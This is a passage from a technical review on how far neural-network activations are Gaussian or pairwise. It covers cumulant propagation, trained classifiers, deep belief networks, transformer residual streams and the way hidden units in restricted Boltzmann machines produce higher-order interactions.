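An invertible weight matrix leaves the Kullback-Leibler divergence between a distribution and its matched Gaussian unchanged, since it transforms both in the same way. Suppose a layer has 256 independent units whose activations are spread evenly over an interval. Each unit's divergence from its matched Gaussian is about 0.25 bits, so the layer's is about 65 bits. The multi-information is zero because the units are independent.

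Multiplying these activations by a random 256 × 256 weight matrix gives pre-activations that are almost exactly Gaussian, both individually and in pairs, but their joint distribution is still 65 bits from its matched Gaussian. The weights have turned the non-Gaussianity of single units into a dependence among many. They have also made the units correlated. The covariances account for about 185 of the roughly 250 bits of multi-information, so a Gaussian captures roughly 74% of the total.

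A test on ten of these pre-activations would find almost no higher-order structure. Each group of four contributes almost nothing, but the layer has 175 million such groups, and larger groups contribute too. Roudi and colleagues warned of a similar problem with small groups of rarely active cells, but the cause here is different. These units are always active, and small groups of them look pairwise because each unit is a sum of many others.

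### When trained weights preserve the suppression

Training adjusts the weights together, so they are no longer independent and the central limit argument doesn't automatically apply. Fischer and colleagues derive conditions under which wide layers still have nearly Gaussian pre-activations:

- Each weight is of order 1/√n, so that no small set of inputs dominates a sum.
- The correlation between any two different units is at most of order 1/n.
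- The weights into any two units pick out nearly separate parts of the previous layer's variation, so that weak correlations don't become strong ones in the next layer.

Under these conditions, all cumulants above the second remain at most of order 1/√n from layer to layer, even if the weights move far from their starting values during training.

The second condition is needed because a cumulant of order k in the next layer includes about n^k terms in which all the sending units are different. The k weights in each term contribute only a factor of n^(−k/2), so the cumulants among the sending units have to be small enough to offset the remaining factor of n^(k/2). In Fischer and colleagues' derivation, they are small enough if the pair correlations are of order 1/n.

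Fischer and colleagues say that untrained random networks meet their conditions, but their calculation averages the covariance over many draws of the weights, so positive and negative values cancel. According to Wu and colleagues, the typical covariance in any single network is of order 1/√n, which is larger than the second condition allows. With correlations that large, Fischer and colleagues' bound on these fourth-order terms would grow as √n. Wu and colleagues prove that the true cumulants still shrink in random networks because the signs of the weights are random. The signs of trained weights aren't guaranteed to be random, so it is best to measure whether a trained network meets the conditions.

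Training could break the conditions in at least two ways. First, a unit might learn to depend on only a few others. If it puts a weight of ½ on each of four independent units and zero on the other 252, its fourth cumulant falls to a quarter of theirs instead of 1/256. Second, many units might learn to respond to the same input feature, and a unit in the next layer might give them all weights of the same sign. If the feature is either present or absent, the sum then takes roughly two values, and adding more such units doesn't make it more Gaussian.

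A layer can break the conditions and still be Gaussian, because the conditions are sufficient but not necessary. For example, Fischer and colleagues point out that two perfectly correlated units can be jointly Gaussian. We therefore need experiments to determine whether trained layers stay close to Gaussian.

### Estimating a network's average output without running it

Wu and colleagues tested this theory with an algorithm that takes the weights of one particular network and estimates its average output over random Gaussian inputs. Every layer has width n and no constants b, and the weights are drawn independently from a Gaussian with variance 2/n. The usual approach is Monte Carlo sampling, which runs the network on N random inputs and averages the results. Its mean squared error is the variance of a single output divided by N.

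The cumulant propagation algorithm starts from the known cumulants of the input distribution and updates them at each step until it reaches the output, without running any inputs through the network. The first cumulant at the output is the estimate. The algorithm keeps cumulants up to a maximum order K. With K = 2, it treats each layer's pre-activations as a Gaussian, the pairwise model for continuous units.

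The weight step uses the formulas given earlier. The activation step has to handle functions such as ReLU, which has no Taylor series at zero because it has a corner there. Wu and colleagues write the function as a sum of Hermite polynomials, which begin 1, z, z² − 1 and z³ − 3z. These polynomials are uncorrelated under a standard Gaussian, so cutting off the sum at a given degree gives the best approximation of that degree in mean squared error. The algorithm adapts the expansion to each unit's mean and variance. A combinatorial formula then gives every new cumulant as a sum of products of old cumulants and Hermite coefficients.

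For two standard Gaussian pre-activations with covariance c, the covariance after ReLU is

0.25c + 0.080c² + 0.007c⁴ + …

At width 256, the covariance between two different units is typically around 1/16, and the first term alone is within 2% of the true value. A unit's variance is its covariance with itself, so c = 1 and the first term gives 0.25, while the true value is 0.34. Widening the network doesn't reduce this error, because the variance doesn't shrink with width.

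To avoid it, the algorithm treats repeated units separately. The variance of φ(z) is the average of φ(z)² minus the square of the average of φ(z), and both averages are one-dimensional integrals that it can compute exactly for ReLU. For ReLU they give 0.5 − 0.16 = 0.34. The same method extends to higher orders by expanding powers of the activation function. For instance, the third cumulant with unit i twice and unit j once becomes

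κ(φᵢ², φⱼ) − 2κ(φᵢ)κ(φᵢ, φⱼ)

where φᵢ is short for φ(zᵢ). No unit is repeated within any of these cumulants.

A second adjustment handles the fourth cumulants that are as large as third ones. When K is odd, the algorithm also tracks the sum of all cumulants of order K + 1 in which units appear in pairs. With K = 1, this is the sum of the variances. When Wu and colleagues ran the algorithm without the two adjustments, its error stopped falling as width increased.

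### Width, depth and precision

Wu and colleagues prove that, with both adjustments, the algorithm's mean squared error is of order 1/n^K for networks of fixed depth with polynomial activation functions. The exponent matches the table of cumulants. With K = 2, for example, the largest cumulants that the algorithm ignores are of order 1/n, so their squares are of order 1/n². A version that stores the cumulants more compactly is faster than sampling by a factor of n when the target error is at most of order 1/n².

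Their main tests used ReLU, which the proof doesn't cover. They varied the width from 4 to 256, the number of hidden layers from 2 to 12 and K from 1 to 4, and took the average of about 17 billion samples as the true answer. At width 256, they compared the compact version with sampling at the same number of arithmetic operations:

| Hidden layers | Result against sampling |
|---|---|
| 2 | better by a factor of about 1,000 |
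| 4 | better by a factor of about 10 to 100 |
| 8 | worse once K reaches 4 |

The results were similar with the GELU and tanh activation functions. The comparison somewhat favors the algorithm because it doesn't count redundant operations that the current code still performs. Measured by running time, the algorithm was still ahead with two hidden layers, but its relative performance was generally worse.

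The losses at eight layers come from errors that build up with depth. Wu and colleagues conjecture that the error is at most a constant times (L/n)^K, where L is the number of hidden layers, and in their tests it grew roughly as L^K once L was large. Under that rule, going from two to eight layers multiplies the error by 4 when K = 1 and by 256 when K = 4. Sampling error doesn't grow with depth. In narrow networks, raising K sometimes made the estimate worse.

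The order an analyst needs therefore depends on the network and the required precision. Ignoring constants and depth, a mean squared error of one part in a thousand at width 256 requires K = 2, because 1/256 is still too large. One part in a million requires K = 3 at that width, but only K = 2 at width 4,096. For the average output of a wide, shallow random network, a Gaussian at each layer is a good description, and third and fourth cumulants matter mainly when the estimate has to be very precise.

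### Rare outputs

Averages are easier to approximate than the probabilities of rare events, which small higher-order cumulants can change substantially. Suppose a variable has zero mean, unit variance and a third cumulant of 0.1. To first order, the probability that it exceeds zero is 49.3%, compared with 50% for a Gaussian. The probability that it exceeds 3 rises from 0.135% to 0.194%, an increase of 44%.

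Wu and colleagues tested this case by replacing the final activation function with a threshold, so that each output was 1 if its pre-activation exceeded 3 and 0 otherwise. The average output is then the probability that the pre-activation exceeds 3. The networks had width 256 and four hidden layers, counting the one with the threshold. The algorithm used K = 3 and took about as much computation as drawing 5,695 samples.

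Sampling does worse than guessing zero when the probability is below one in 5,695. At probabilities 100 times lower, about two in a million, cumulant propagation had a relative error below 30%. It continued to beat every alternative until the probabilities were nearly 10,000 times lower. Below that, no method was much better than guessing zero.

One alternative method used samples to estimate the mean and variance of each final pre-activation, then assumed a Gaussian distribution. Computing the mean and variance by cumulant propagation gave similar results, so most of the error came from ignoring the third and higher cumulants, which a pairwise description leaves out. Adding a third cumulant estimated from samples reduced the error, and computing that cumulant from the weights instead reduced it further.

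A Gaussian can therefore be adequate for a network's typical behaviour but not for its rare behaviour, even in the same layer. Wu and colleagues study rare events because a dangerous behaviour might never appear in the training samples. An analyst with a similar concern shouldn't rely on a high pairwise share, since events this rare contribute very little to the multi-information.

### Random inputs and random weights

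Much of the theory of wide networks also concerns Gaussian distributions and departures from them, but those distributions come from varying the weights while holding the inputs fixed. An activation distribution comes from varying the inputs to a single network.

Whether a connection's output is Gaussian can depend on whether we vary the weight or the input. Let the input x be +1 or −1 with equal probability, let the weight w come from a standard Gaussian, and let z = wx. If we fix x = 1 and draw many weights, z is Gaussian. If we fix w = 0.7 and draw many inputs, z is always +0.7 or −0.7, which is far from Gaussian.

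When inputs are fixed and weights vary, the outputs of an infinitely wide network follow a Gaussian process. Non-Gaussian corrections in that theory describe how finite width changes the distribution over networks, not whether three neurons in a particular network depend on each other across inputs. In the infinite-width limit, different neurons in a layer are independent across networks, yet two neurons in one trained network can be strongly correlated across images.

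Another limitation of the random-weights view, as Fischer and colleagues point out, is that it can't show how a network uses correlations between particular pixels. The theory describes the data only through the overlap between pairs of inputs, found by multiplying corresponding pixels and adding up the products. Rearranging the pixels of every image in the same way leaves these overlaps unchanged, so the theory gives identical results for the original and the scrambled images.

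The two views are easy to confuse because they sometimes give the same numbers in wide networks. Fischer and colleagues note that one wide random network typically resembles the average over all of them. For a fixed pair of inputs, values are therefore distributed across the neurons of a single network in nearly the same way as one neuron's value is distributed across many networks. Both distributions are distinct from that of one neuron's activations across inputs.

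Wu and colleagues study random networks but treat each network's weights as fixed. Their algorithm uses the actual weights of the network it analyses, and they average over networks only afterwards, to measure the algorithm's typical error.

### Beyond random weights

The guarantees still require independent Gaussian weights and Gaussian inputs. They don't apply to a language model processing text, because its weights come from training and its inputs have no simple formula.

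Wu and colleagues tried the method on weights that changed during training. They trained a network of width 8 to imitate a random one of width 16, using estimates from cumulant propagation with K = 2 in place of samples. This worked, but slightly less efficiently than ordinary training with a similar amount of computation. They suggest this may be because the estimates are reliable only for random networks, or because the errors in cumulant propagation are systematic, whereas sampling errors tend to cancel over many training steps.

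They describe learned networks as a key open challenge. They propose treating trained weights as a structured part, selected because it lowers the loss, plus a random part to which the existing theory might apply. They expect that finding the structured part would require the training history as well as the final weights.

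## What has been measured in trained networks

Few experiments have directly tested whether trained layers are close to pairwise, a question theory can't settle. In the most direct test, from the master's thesis *Plasticity across neural hierarchies in artificial neural network* (Polytechnic of Turin, 2023), Orientale Caputo fitted an Ising model to every hidden layer of a trained network and found that the fit got worse with depth. Fischer and colleagues had earlier found what looks like the opposite in small image classifiers, where higher-order structure mattered mainly in the first layer and means and covariances were nearly enough after that.

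### A deep belief network, layer by layer

In a thesis, Orientale Caputo trained three deep belief networks, one each on handwritten digits (MNIST), pictures of clothing and handwritten letters. A deep belief network learns to generate data that resemble its training images. Its units are binary, and each switches on at random with a probability that depends on a weighted sum of the units in a neighbouring layer. Each network in the thesis had 784 input units, one per pixel, and ten hidden layers with 500, 250, 120, 60, 30, 25, 20, 15, 10 and 5 units. The layers were trained one at a time: the first hidden layer learned to model the images, its on-off states became the training data for the second layer, and so on.

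Binary units suit this test because they don't need thresholding, which could create or erase interactions. For each layer, Orientale Caputo fitted the pairwise model P₂ by Boltzmann learning, then divided D(P‖P₂), the number of bits the pairwise model misses, by the number of units. The early layers were closer to pairwise than the deep ones. Orientale Caputo suggests that early units detect simple edges and are weakly correlated, while deep units combine those edges and depend on each other in more complex ways.

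A second measurement doesn't need a fitted model. In the ±1 coding, the interaction coefficient for a group A of units is

g_A = 2⁻ⁿ Σ (product of the sᵢ in A) · ln P(s)

where n is the number of units in the analysis and the sum runs over all 2ⁿ states. For three units, the coefficient of the full triplet is θ₁₂₃/8, as in the earlier conversion between codings. The strength of order k is the root mean square of these coefficients over all groups of k units. The thesis computes it for ten randomly chosen units in a layer, repeats this 20 times and takes the average. Higher-order terms were again stronger in the deep layers.

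### What the narrowing layers could explain

Depth and width change together in this network, so either could be responsible for the trend. The random samples of ten units show the problem most clearly. Ten units are 2% of the first hidden layer, half of the seventh and all of the ninth. (The tenth has only five units.)

If every layer consisted of separate parity triplets, higher-order structure per unit would be the same at every depth. The 500-unit layer would have 166 triplets, and only about one random sample in a thousand would contain a complete one. In the 15-unit layer, an average sample would contain 1.3 complete triplets. The measured third-order strength would therefore rise steeply with depth, even though the structure per unit stayed the same.

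Sampling error in the log-probabilities also looks like interaction, because it doesn't cancel in a root mean square. Ten binary units have 1,024 states. If 60,000 samples, one per MNIST training image, were spread evenly over them, the sampling error in each coefficient would be about 0.004. If half of the states were so rare that the errors in their log-probabilities were around 1, the error in each coefficient would be about 0.02. The errors affect every order equally, because each coefficient combines all 1,024 log-probabilities with different signs. More states are rare when units are strongly dependent, so the noise could plausibly grow with depth. States that never appear leave the coefficients undefined, as with θ₁₂₃, and the thesis doesn't explain how such states were handled.

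The divergence measurement uses the whole layer, so it avoids the problem of random samples. But it requires the layer's entropy, which nobody can estimate directly for 500 units from 60,000 samples. With that many samples, the naive estimate can't exceed 15.9 bits. If the true entropy were 100 bits, this would create at least 84 bits of false higher-order structure, or 0.17 bits per unit. That bias would make the wide early layers look less pairwise, the opposite of the reported trend. The calculation also needs the fitted model's normalizing constant Z, and an error in Z could shift the result either way. The thesis explains how the Ising model was fitted but not how Z or the entropy was estimated.

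Even a perfect estimate of D(P‖P₂) would not measure the total dependence among units. If early units are nearly independent, as the thesis suggests, a pairwise model can miss only a few bits per unit, whatever share of the dependence it captures. The thesis does not report multi-information, which measures total dependence, so the rising divergence does not show that the pairwise share falls.

The two measurements agree despite having different known problems, so a real change with depth is plausible, but a network with layers of equal width would test this much better.

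### One parameter and many orders

A layer with interactions of many orders may still have a simple description. Orientale Caputo compared each layer with the hierarchical feature model, which puts the units in order from general to specific. If m is the position of the last active unit, with m = 0 when all units are silent, the model is

P(x) ∝ exp(−g · max(m − 1, 0))

The only parameter, g, sets how strongly the model favours states without specific features. For a given m, every unit before position m is on or off with equal probability.

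Expanding the exponent shows the interactions. For four units coded 0 and 1, max(m − 1, 0) equals

x₂ + 2x₃ + 3x₄ − x₂x₃ − x₂x₄ − 2x₃x₄ + x₂x₃x₄

The last term makes the triplet coefficient θ₂₃₄ equal to −g. With n units, the model has interactions up to order n − 1, all set by the same number. A pairwise model of ten units has 55 parameters.

For all three image sets, the divergence from the best-fitting hierarchical model fell with depth. On the digits, the model also predicted how often each unit was active in the last two layers, but not in the first two. The best-fitting value of g moved towards ln 2, at which every value of m is equally likely. Orientale Caputo concludes that a one-parameter model with interactions of many orders describes the deep layers better, while the early layers need a pairwise model with many parameters.

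The parameter count slightly understates the model's flexibility because the analyst must also order the units, and ten units have 3.6 million possible orders. Narrow layers also have fewer states that the model could get wrong, so width could again contribute to the trend.

A layer that resembles the hierarchical model can have a simple higher-order description and still be close to pairwise in bits. With four units and g = ln 2, for example, the triplet coefficient is −0.69, but the multi-information is only 0.052 bits, and a pairwise model captures 94% of it.

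### Classifiers that learn from means and covariances

Fischer and colleagues didn't fit a distribution to each layer. They asked how well a classifier performs if it can learn only from certain statistics. Their MNIST networks had one to four hidden layers of 100 units each, with the activation function z + 0.5z². They trained the networks in three ways and tested all of them on real images:

| What the network learned from | What the inner layers could use | Accuracy |
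|---|---|---|
| real images | all statistics | about 94% |
| samples from a Gaussian fitted to each digit | all statistics | 2.4 points lower |
| the mean and covariance of each digit | means and covariances only | 3.3 points lower |

In the second case, the network was trained only on Gaussian samples. These matched real digits in the average brightness of each pixel and the covariance of each pair of pixels, and they were still recognisable as digits. In the third case, training used no individual images. For each digit, Fischer and colleagues propagated the mean and covariance of the inputs through the layers to calculate the mean and covariance of the outputs. These determine the mean squared error, so the researchers could adjust the weights to reduce it. They then used the resulting weights in an ordinary network.

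Most of the loss in accuracy comes from simplifying the images. Restricting the inner layers as well lowers accuracy by only another 0.9 points. This is good evidence that later layers can do most of this task with means and covariances, though it doesn't show that the activations of the network trained on real images were Gaussian. A layer could have strong higher-order dependence that the next layer doesn't use, and this dependence wouldn't affect accuracy.

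Each Gaussian describes one digit. A covariance matrix for 784 pixels has 307,720 distinct entries, so the means and covariances of all ten digits contain about 3 million numbers. Pooling the digits would produce a mixture of ten Gaussians, which is generally not Gaussian, but here the labels separate the digits.

In another experiment, Fischer and colleagues used inputs from four Gaussian clusters at the corners of a square, with opposite corners belonging to the same class. They carried the mean and covariance of each cluster through ReLU networks and compared the predicted output distribution with the actual one. Across 50 networks, the prediction was less accurate after training than with random weights, and its error grew with depth, but the errors stayed modest. The trained networks reached 97.0% accuracy, where the best possible is 97.5%. The comparison covers only the output, and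 the inputs were already Gaussian within each cluster.

In the same task, the means and covariances depend on how the analyst groups the inputs. The four clusters have different means and the same covariance, while the two classes have the same mean and different covariances. A network trained on either description could reach at least 91% accuracy, but the solutions differed. When Fischer and colleagues switched from the class description to the cluster description halfway through training, the weights changed about as fast as at the beginning. Switching from the cluster description to real samples caused no such increase. Networks that learn from samples therefore seem to find solutions close to those based on cluster means, even though the samples aren't labeled by cluster.

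### When means and covariances fail, and when they seem to win

Fischer and colleagues trained networks to distinguish two classes with identical means and covariances but third cumulants of opposite sign. Ordinary networks classified at least 96% of the test inputs correctly, while a model restricted to means and covariances did no better than chance. Giving the restricted model's first layer access to the third cumulants of the inputs raised its accuracy almost to that of the ordinary networks, even though its later layers still used only means and covariances.

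Here the task depends entirely on higher-order structure in the inputs. The first activation function converts that structure into differences in means and covariances, by the mechanism described in the previous section, and the later layers can work with those differences alone. A Gaussian approximation can therefore be good in a late layer even for a task like this.

On CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes, networks with two hidden layers reached 34.8% accuracy when they learned from real images, while the model restricted to means and covariances reached 37.6%. Fischer and colleagues suggest that the restricted model did better because it used averages over all 50,000 training images, while the ordinary network learned from batches of 100. They attribute the lack of any benefit from higher-order cumulants to the size of the images. A first-layer unit sums 3,072 input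 values, compared with 784 for the digit images, and summing more values suppresses these cumulants more strongly.

Both figures are well above the 10% that guessing would give, but far below what other architectures achieve on the same photographs, such as convolutional networks, which apply small filters to one patch of an image at a time. Fischer and colleagues say that means and covariances only partly capture the structure of such images, and that the architectures differ in the statistics they extract. The CIFAR-10 result is therefore evidence about small fully connected networks, and doesn't show that a network could classify photographs well without higher-order structure.

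### A matched Gaussian inside a transformer

Unlike these networks, a transformer keeps a running list of numbers at each token, called the residual stream, which every layer reads and adds its output to. In *Off-Axis, On Purpose*, Oskin (2026) compared real and matched-Gaussian states of the residual stream in transformers of the same type and size as GPT-2 small, with 12 layers and 768 numbers in the stream. The paper is mainly about the directions in which layers write and uses the comparison to explain a detail, but the comparison bears directly on whether means and covariances are enough.

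The test summarises a layer by a matrix in two ways. One is a linear regression that predicts the layer's output from its input state. The other is the average slope, which is how much the output changes when the state changes slightly, averaged over states. By Stein's lemma, the two matrices are the same if the states are jointly Gaussian, but they can differ for other distributions.

A single unit h with output h³ shows why. If h is a standard Gaussian, the regression slope and the average slope are both 3. If h is +1 or −1 with equal probability, the output always equals h, so the regression slope is 1. The average slope is still 3, because the slope of h³ is 3h².

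Oskin measured the cosine similarity between the two matrices, which is 1 when they are proportional and 0 when they are orthogonal. The similarity was 0.44 on real states and 0.98 on synthetic states with the same mean and covariance. The synthetic result is close to the value of 1 that the lemma requires, so estimation error can't easily explain the low value on real states. The residual stream is clearly not Gaussian, and the difference is large enough to change a standard summary of what a layer does.

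The test doesn't show whether a similarity below 1 comes from an interaction among three or more units. Suppose a layer cubes two independent units separately, one a standard Gaussian and the other always +1 or −1. The regression matrix has 3 and 1 on its diagonal, the average-slope matrix has 3 and 3, and their similarity is 0.89. It is below 1 only because the second unit is non-Gaussian. Real states also come from many kinds of tokens, which could cause a misfit in the same way as mixed classes. Applying the earlier controls for single units and classes would show how much of the gap remains.

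The result agrees with the experiment by Giglemiani and colleagues described earlier, in which GPT-2 small responded differently to real activations and Gaussian ones. Neither experiment shows whether the structure that means and covariances don't capture is third-order, fourth-order or higher, and both used models far smaller than current language models.

Oskin compared the five usable networks from nine training runs, so the figures describe successful runs of one design. Testing several sizes would show whether activations in transformers become closer to Gaussian as width increases, as they do in random networks.

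### Kurtosis across inputs and across coordinates

Many papers on transformers report kurtosis, which measures how much extreme values contribute to a distribution. It is the average fourth power of the deviations from the mean, divided by the square of the variance. A Gaussian has a kurtosis of 3, so "excess kurtosis" is kurtosis minus 3. Whether a high value is evidence against a Gaussian description of activations depends on which values are included in the average.

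An analyst can compute a statistic for one unit across many inputs, which describes that unit's activation distribution, or across the units of a layer for a single input, which compares the entries of one activation vector. *From Attention to Activation* (Kaul, Ma and colleagues, 2024) uses the second method. It calculates the kurtosis across the entries of the residual stream at one token position, then averages the results.

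A GPT-2-style model with 1.4 billion parameters had an average activation kurtosis of 1,657 at the first token and 352 at later tokens. A few entries, the same ones for every input, were far larger than the rest. Changing the attention calculation and the optimizer, the algorithm that updates the weights during training, reduced both values to about 3 and left the model's predictions about as good as before.

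These values are compatible with an exactly Gaussian activation distribution. To explain the effect, Kaul and colleagues describe a simplified vector with one large entry and independent standard Gaussians for the rest. If the large entry varies across inputs as a Gaussian with a fixed mean, the activation distribution is jointly Gaussian and its units are independent. With 1,000 units and a large enough outlier, the kurtosis across entries would still be about 1,000. The outlier affects only the mean of one unit, which a pairwise model matches.

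The reverse can also happen. Suppose a layer's activations are always either one long list of numbers that looks like a sample from a Gaussian or the same list with every sign reversed. The kurtosis across entries is then about 3 on every input, but across inputs each unit takes only two values, and any unit determines all the others.

Zhou and Bordelon (2026), in *Sliding Networks*, also look across entries, plotting GPT-2's activations for one input against those for another, with one point per unit. The points form a roughly Gaussian cloud for the residual stream, but not for the units inside a layer before the activation function. Their theory of very large networks predicts that residual entries remain Gaussian during training with some optimizers but generally not with Adam, a very common one. Kaul and colleagues likewise found much lower kurtosis after training without Adam. A cloud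 can look Gaussian even when a handful of outliers dominate the kurtosis, so the GPT-2 plot doesn't necessarily contradict Kaul and colleagues' measurements.

*The Quantization Benefits of Residual-Free Transformers* (Ji, Sabanayagam et al., 2026) compares 24-layer transformers with and without residual connections, which add a layer's input to its output. Activations developed heavy tails during training in a standard transformer with residual connections. In a transformer without them, trained with suitable initial weights and optimizer, excess kurtosis stayed near zero and was 0.259 in layer 16 after 50,000 training steps.

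They explain this by extending the central limit argument from the previous section. A residual connection adds each unit's old value without mixing it with other units' values, so averaging doesn't remove the unit's heavy tail. They prove this under simplifying assumptions, including that the units are independent.

The histograms of Ji and colleagues seem to pool all activations in a layer, across both tokens and units. Pooling mixes differences between units with variation across inputs. If half of a layer's units are Gaussian with a variance of 1 and half are Gaussian with a variance of 9, all with zero mean, the pooled excess kurtosis is 1.9 even though every unit is exactly Gaussian. Comparing the two designs still helps show how training shapes activations, but it doesn't measure how much of their statistical structure is pairwise.

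Each unit's kurtosis across inputs would be easy to calculate from recordings such as those in *ICA Lens* (2026), which sampled a million token positions for each of three language models. This would be a useful first check on the residual stream, but it can't distinguish independent heavy-tailed units from units with strong triplet interactions.

### Gaussian noise and Ising models in other studies

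*Copying Before Suppression* (2026) replaces activations at a chosen word with random Gaussian vectors of the same magnitude. Early in training, this raised a language model's score for choosing the correct name by 0.920, compared with 0.953 when the replacement activations came from a different prompt. At the end of training, both replacements lowered the score by about 4.12. The similar effects show that the changes in score came from disrupting the original activation. The experiment doesn't test how well a Gaussian describes activations, because the random vectors match the magnitude of the real ones but not their covariances.

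*A Spin Glass Characterization of Neural Networks* (2025) also uses an Ising model, but builds it from the weights of a feedforward network. It treats neurons as magnetic spins and derives the couplings between them from the network's connections. The model can be used to compare trained and random networks. Because its couplings aren't fitted to activations on real inputs, it can't show how well a pairwise model describes those activations. Bhalla and colleagues did fit an Ising model to real records of SAE latents, as described in the first section, but they used it to find clusters.

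*Exact Gaussian Moment Matching for Residual Networks* (Kuang and Lin, 2026) improves methods that carry only means and covariances through a network. It derives exact formulas for several activation functions, including GELU and ReLU, and for layers with residual connections. Kuang and Lin tested the method on random networks and on a network with uncertain weights. A natural next step would be to apply it to the activations of a trained transformer.

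### How far the results conflict

The deep belief network and the classifiers appear to disagree about where higher-order structure lies. The table compares what each experiment tested, along with the transformer experiment:

| | Deep belief network | Small classifiers | Transformer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Units | binary, partly random | continuous | continuous |
| Inputs | all classes pooled | each class or cluster separately | all tokens pooled |
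| Pairwise description | Ising model of each layer | mean and covariance of each group | mean and covariance of all states |
| Criterion | bits missed per unit | accuracy, or fit to the output | agreement of two linear summaries |

Pooling the digits could by itself explain much of the apparent conflict. If a network's deep layers separate the digits well, the activations for each digit can be close to Gaussian while the pooled activations form distinct clusters. An experiment that uses the digit labels would then find little structure beyond means and covariances in those layers, while one that pools the inputs could find strong higher-order interactions.

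The criteria also differ. A deep belief network is trained to reproduce the whole distribution of its data, including any higher-order structure, while the classifiers are trained to minimise mean squared error. A dependence that doesn't change the means or variances of the classifiers' outputs would therefore count as missing bits in the first experiment but wouldn't affect the error in the second.

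Layer width could also help explain the difference between the networks. In the deep belief network, each unit in the first hidden layer sums 784 pixels, while each unit in the ninth sums the outputs of only 15 units. If the terms were independent, the scaling rule from the previous section would shrink third cumulants to about 1/28 in the first layer but only to about 1/4 in the ninth. The sums would therefore be less Gaussian in the deep layers even if training had no effect on them. In the MNIST classifiers, every hidden layer had 100 units, so this shrinkage didn't weaken in the same way after the first hidden layer.

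Given these differences, both results could be correct, but either might fail under the other's conditions. A useful experiment would train one network with layers of equal width and measure the pairwise share, the multi-information and the classification accuracy at each depth. It would do this once for inputs pooled across classes and once within each class, using groups of the same size and similar activity rates. If the higher-order part grew with depth only in the pooled data, differences between classes would be the likely cause. If it also grew within each class, neither class differences nor narrowing layers could explain that growth.

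## How hidden variables produce higher-order interactions

A hidden variable influences the measured units without being one of them. For example, the digit in an image influences many units of a classifier at once. Hidden variables, such as this digit or the unrecorded nerve cells discussed earlier, can produce higher-order interactions even among units that have no direct effect on each other.

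Suppose a hidden cause is on for 10% of inputs. Each of three units is active with probability 0.8 when the cause is on and 0.05 when it is off, and the units are independent in each case. The probability of each joint state of the units is an average over the two cases, weighted by how often they occur. For example, all three units are active with probability 0.1 × 0.8³ + 0.9 × 0.05³ = 0.0513.

| Units active | Number of such states | Probability of each | Chance that the cause is on |
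|---|---|---|---|
| none | 1 | 0.7724 | 0.1% |
| one | 3 | 0.0438 | 7% |
| two | 3 | 0.0149 | 86% |
| three | 1 | 0.0513 | 99.8% |

In the 0/1 coding, these probabilities give a pair interaction θ₁₂ of 1.79 and a triplet interaction θ₁₂₃ of 0.52. The triplet interaction arises because unit 3 carries information about the cause. When unit 3 is active, the cause is on with probability 64%, compared with 2% when unit 3 is silent. As a result, the odds ratio between units 1 and 2 is 10.1 when unit 3 is active and 6.0 when it is silent.

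Now add the cause as a fourth unit h, which is 1 when the cause is on and 0 when it is off. The log-probability becomes

ln P = −2.94(x₁ + x₂ + x₃) − 6.87h + 4.33h(x₁ + x₂ + x₃) + constant

The only couplings left are the three between h and the original units. Each equals 4.33, the difference between the log-odds of 0.8 and of 0.05. The interactions among the original units exist only when the analyst does not record the cause, h.

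The triplet interaction is also unimportant here. The pairwise model captures 99.7% of the three units' 0.258 bits of multi-information, missing only 0.0007 bits. A test on 10,000 independent inputs would still usually detect the triplet term.

Recording a fourth unit driven by the same cause changes the coefficients considerably. The pair interactions fall to 0.78, the triplet interactions rise to 2.17, and a four-way interaction of −4.57 appears. The cause and the first three units are unchanged, but the coefficients among those three units now describe inputs on which the fourth is silent. The pairwise model misses 2.2% of the multi-information among the four units, about eight times the fraction it missed for three.

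Other hidden causes leave a larger gap. If the cause is on for half of the inputs, and each of three units is active with probability 0.5 when the cause is on and never when it is off, then θ₁₂₃ is −2.20 and the pairwise share is 86%.

### Summing out hidden units

The restricted Boltzmann machine extends this example to any number of causes. It has a layer of visible units, which represent the measured units, and a layer of hidden units. Every coupling, or weight, connects a visible unit to a hidden one. The worked example is such a machine with three visible units and one hidden unit.

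Bulso and Roudi (2021), in *Restricted Boltzmann Machines as Models of Interacting Variables*, derive the exact interactions among binary visible units. Adding up the probabilities over all the states of a hidden unit leaves a single term in the log-probability of the visible ones:

K(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + w₃x₃ + …)

where wᵢ is the weight to visible unit i. K(q) is the logarithm of the average of exp(qz), taken over the values z of the hidden unit when all visible units are silent. Since each x is 0 or 1, subtracting values of K gives the interactions:

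pair: K(w₁ + w₂) − K(w₁) − K(w₂)

triplet: K(w₁ + w₂ + w₃) − K(w₁ + w₂) − K(w₁ + w₃) − K(w₂ + w₃) + K(w₁) + K(w₂) + K(w₃)

Higher orders continue the same pattern of alternating signs. In the worked example, K is 0.075 for one active unit, 1.943 for two and 6.122 for three. The pair interaction is 1.943 − 2 × 0.075 = 1.79, and the triplet interaction is 6.122 − 3 × 1.943 + 3 × 0.075 = 0.52, as before.

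The contributions of several independent hidden units add up. A hidden unit contributes to a group's interaction only if it has nonzero weights to every member of the group. For instance, if no hidden unit connects to more than four visible units, there are no interactions above order four.

### Why Gaussian hidden units produce only pairs

K is the function whose expansion defines the cumulants of the hidden unit. For small weights, a hidden unit therefore contributes approximately

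κₛ × w₁ × w₂ × … × wₛ

to an interaction of order s, where κₛ is its own cumulant of that order. The third cumulant of a hidden unit produces triplet interactions among the visible units, its fourth produces four-way interactions, and so on.

A Gaussian hidden unit has no cumulants above the second, so its K contains only q and q². Because q is a weighted sum of visible units, q² contains products of at most two of them. The interactions that the hidden unit produces are therefore exactly pairwise, whatever the size of the weights. Such a unit is called linear because its average value is a linear function of its input.

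Only Gaussian hidden units are limited to pairwise interactions. Bulso and Roudi show this using a theorem by Marcinkiewicz (1939), which implies that K can't be a polynomial of degree three or higher. For general weights, non-Gaussian hidden units therefore produce interactions of every order, and no type of hidden unit produces only triplets.

| Activation function of the hidden unit | Values it takes | Interactions among visible units |
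|---|---|---|
| Linear | any number | pairs only |
| ReLU | zero or positive numbers | all orders, but nearly pairwise if its input stays above threshold |
| Step | 0 or 1 | all orders |
| Exponential | counts 0, 1, 2, … | all orders, and they can grow with order |

Particular weights can still make the contributions at some orders cancel. An exponential hidden unit contributes to a group's interaction its average count at rest times the product of (e^w − 1) over the units in the group. Suppose four such hidden units each have an average count of 1 at rest, and their (e^w − 1) factors for three visible units are all +½ or −½. The signs follow the four permitted parity states: (+, +, +), (+, −, −), (−, +, −) and (−, −, +). The single-unit and pair contributions then cancel, but the triplet contributions add up to ½. Bulso and Roudi also built a machine with four exponential hidden units and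 a pure triplet interaction, and its samples matched the predicted probabilities.

### Random and trained machines mostly favour low orders

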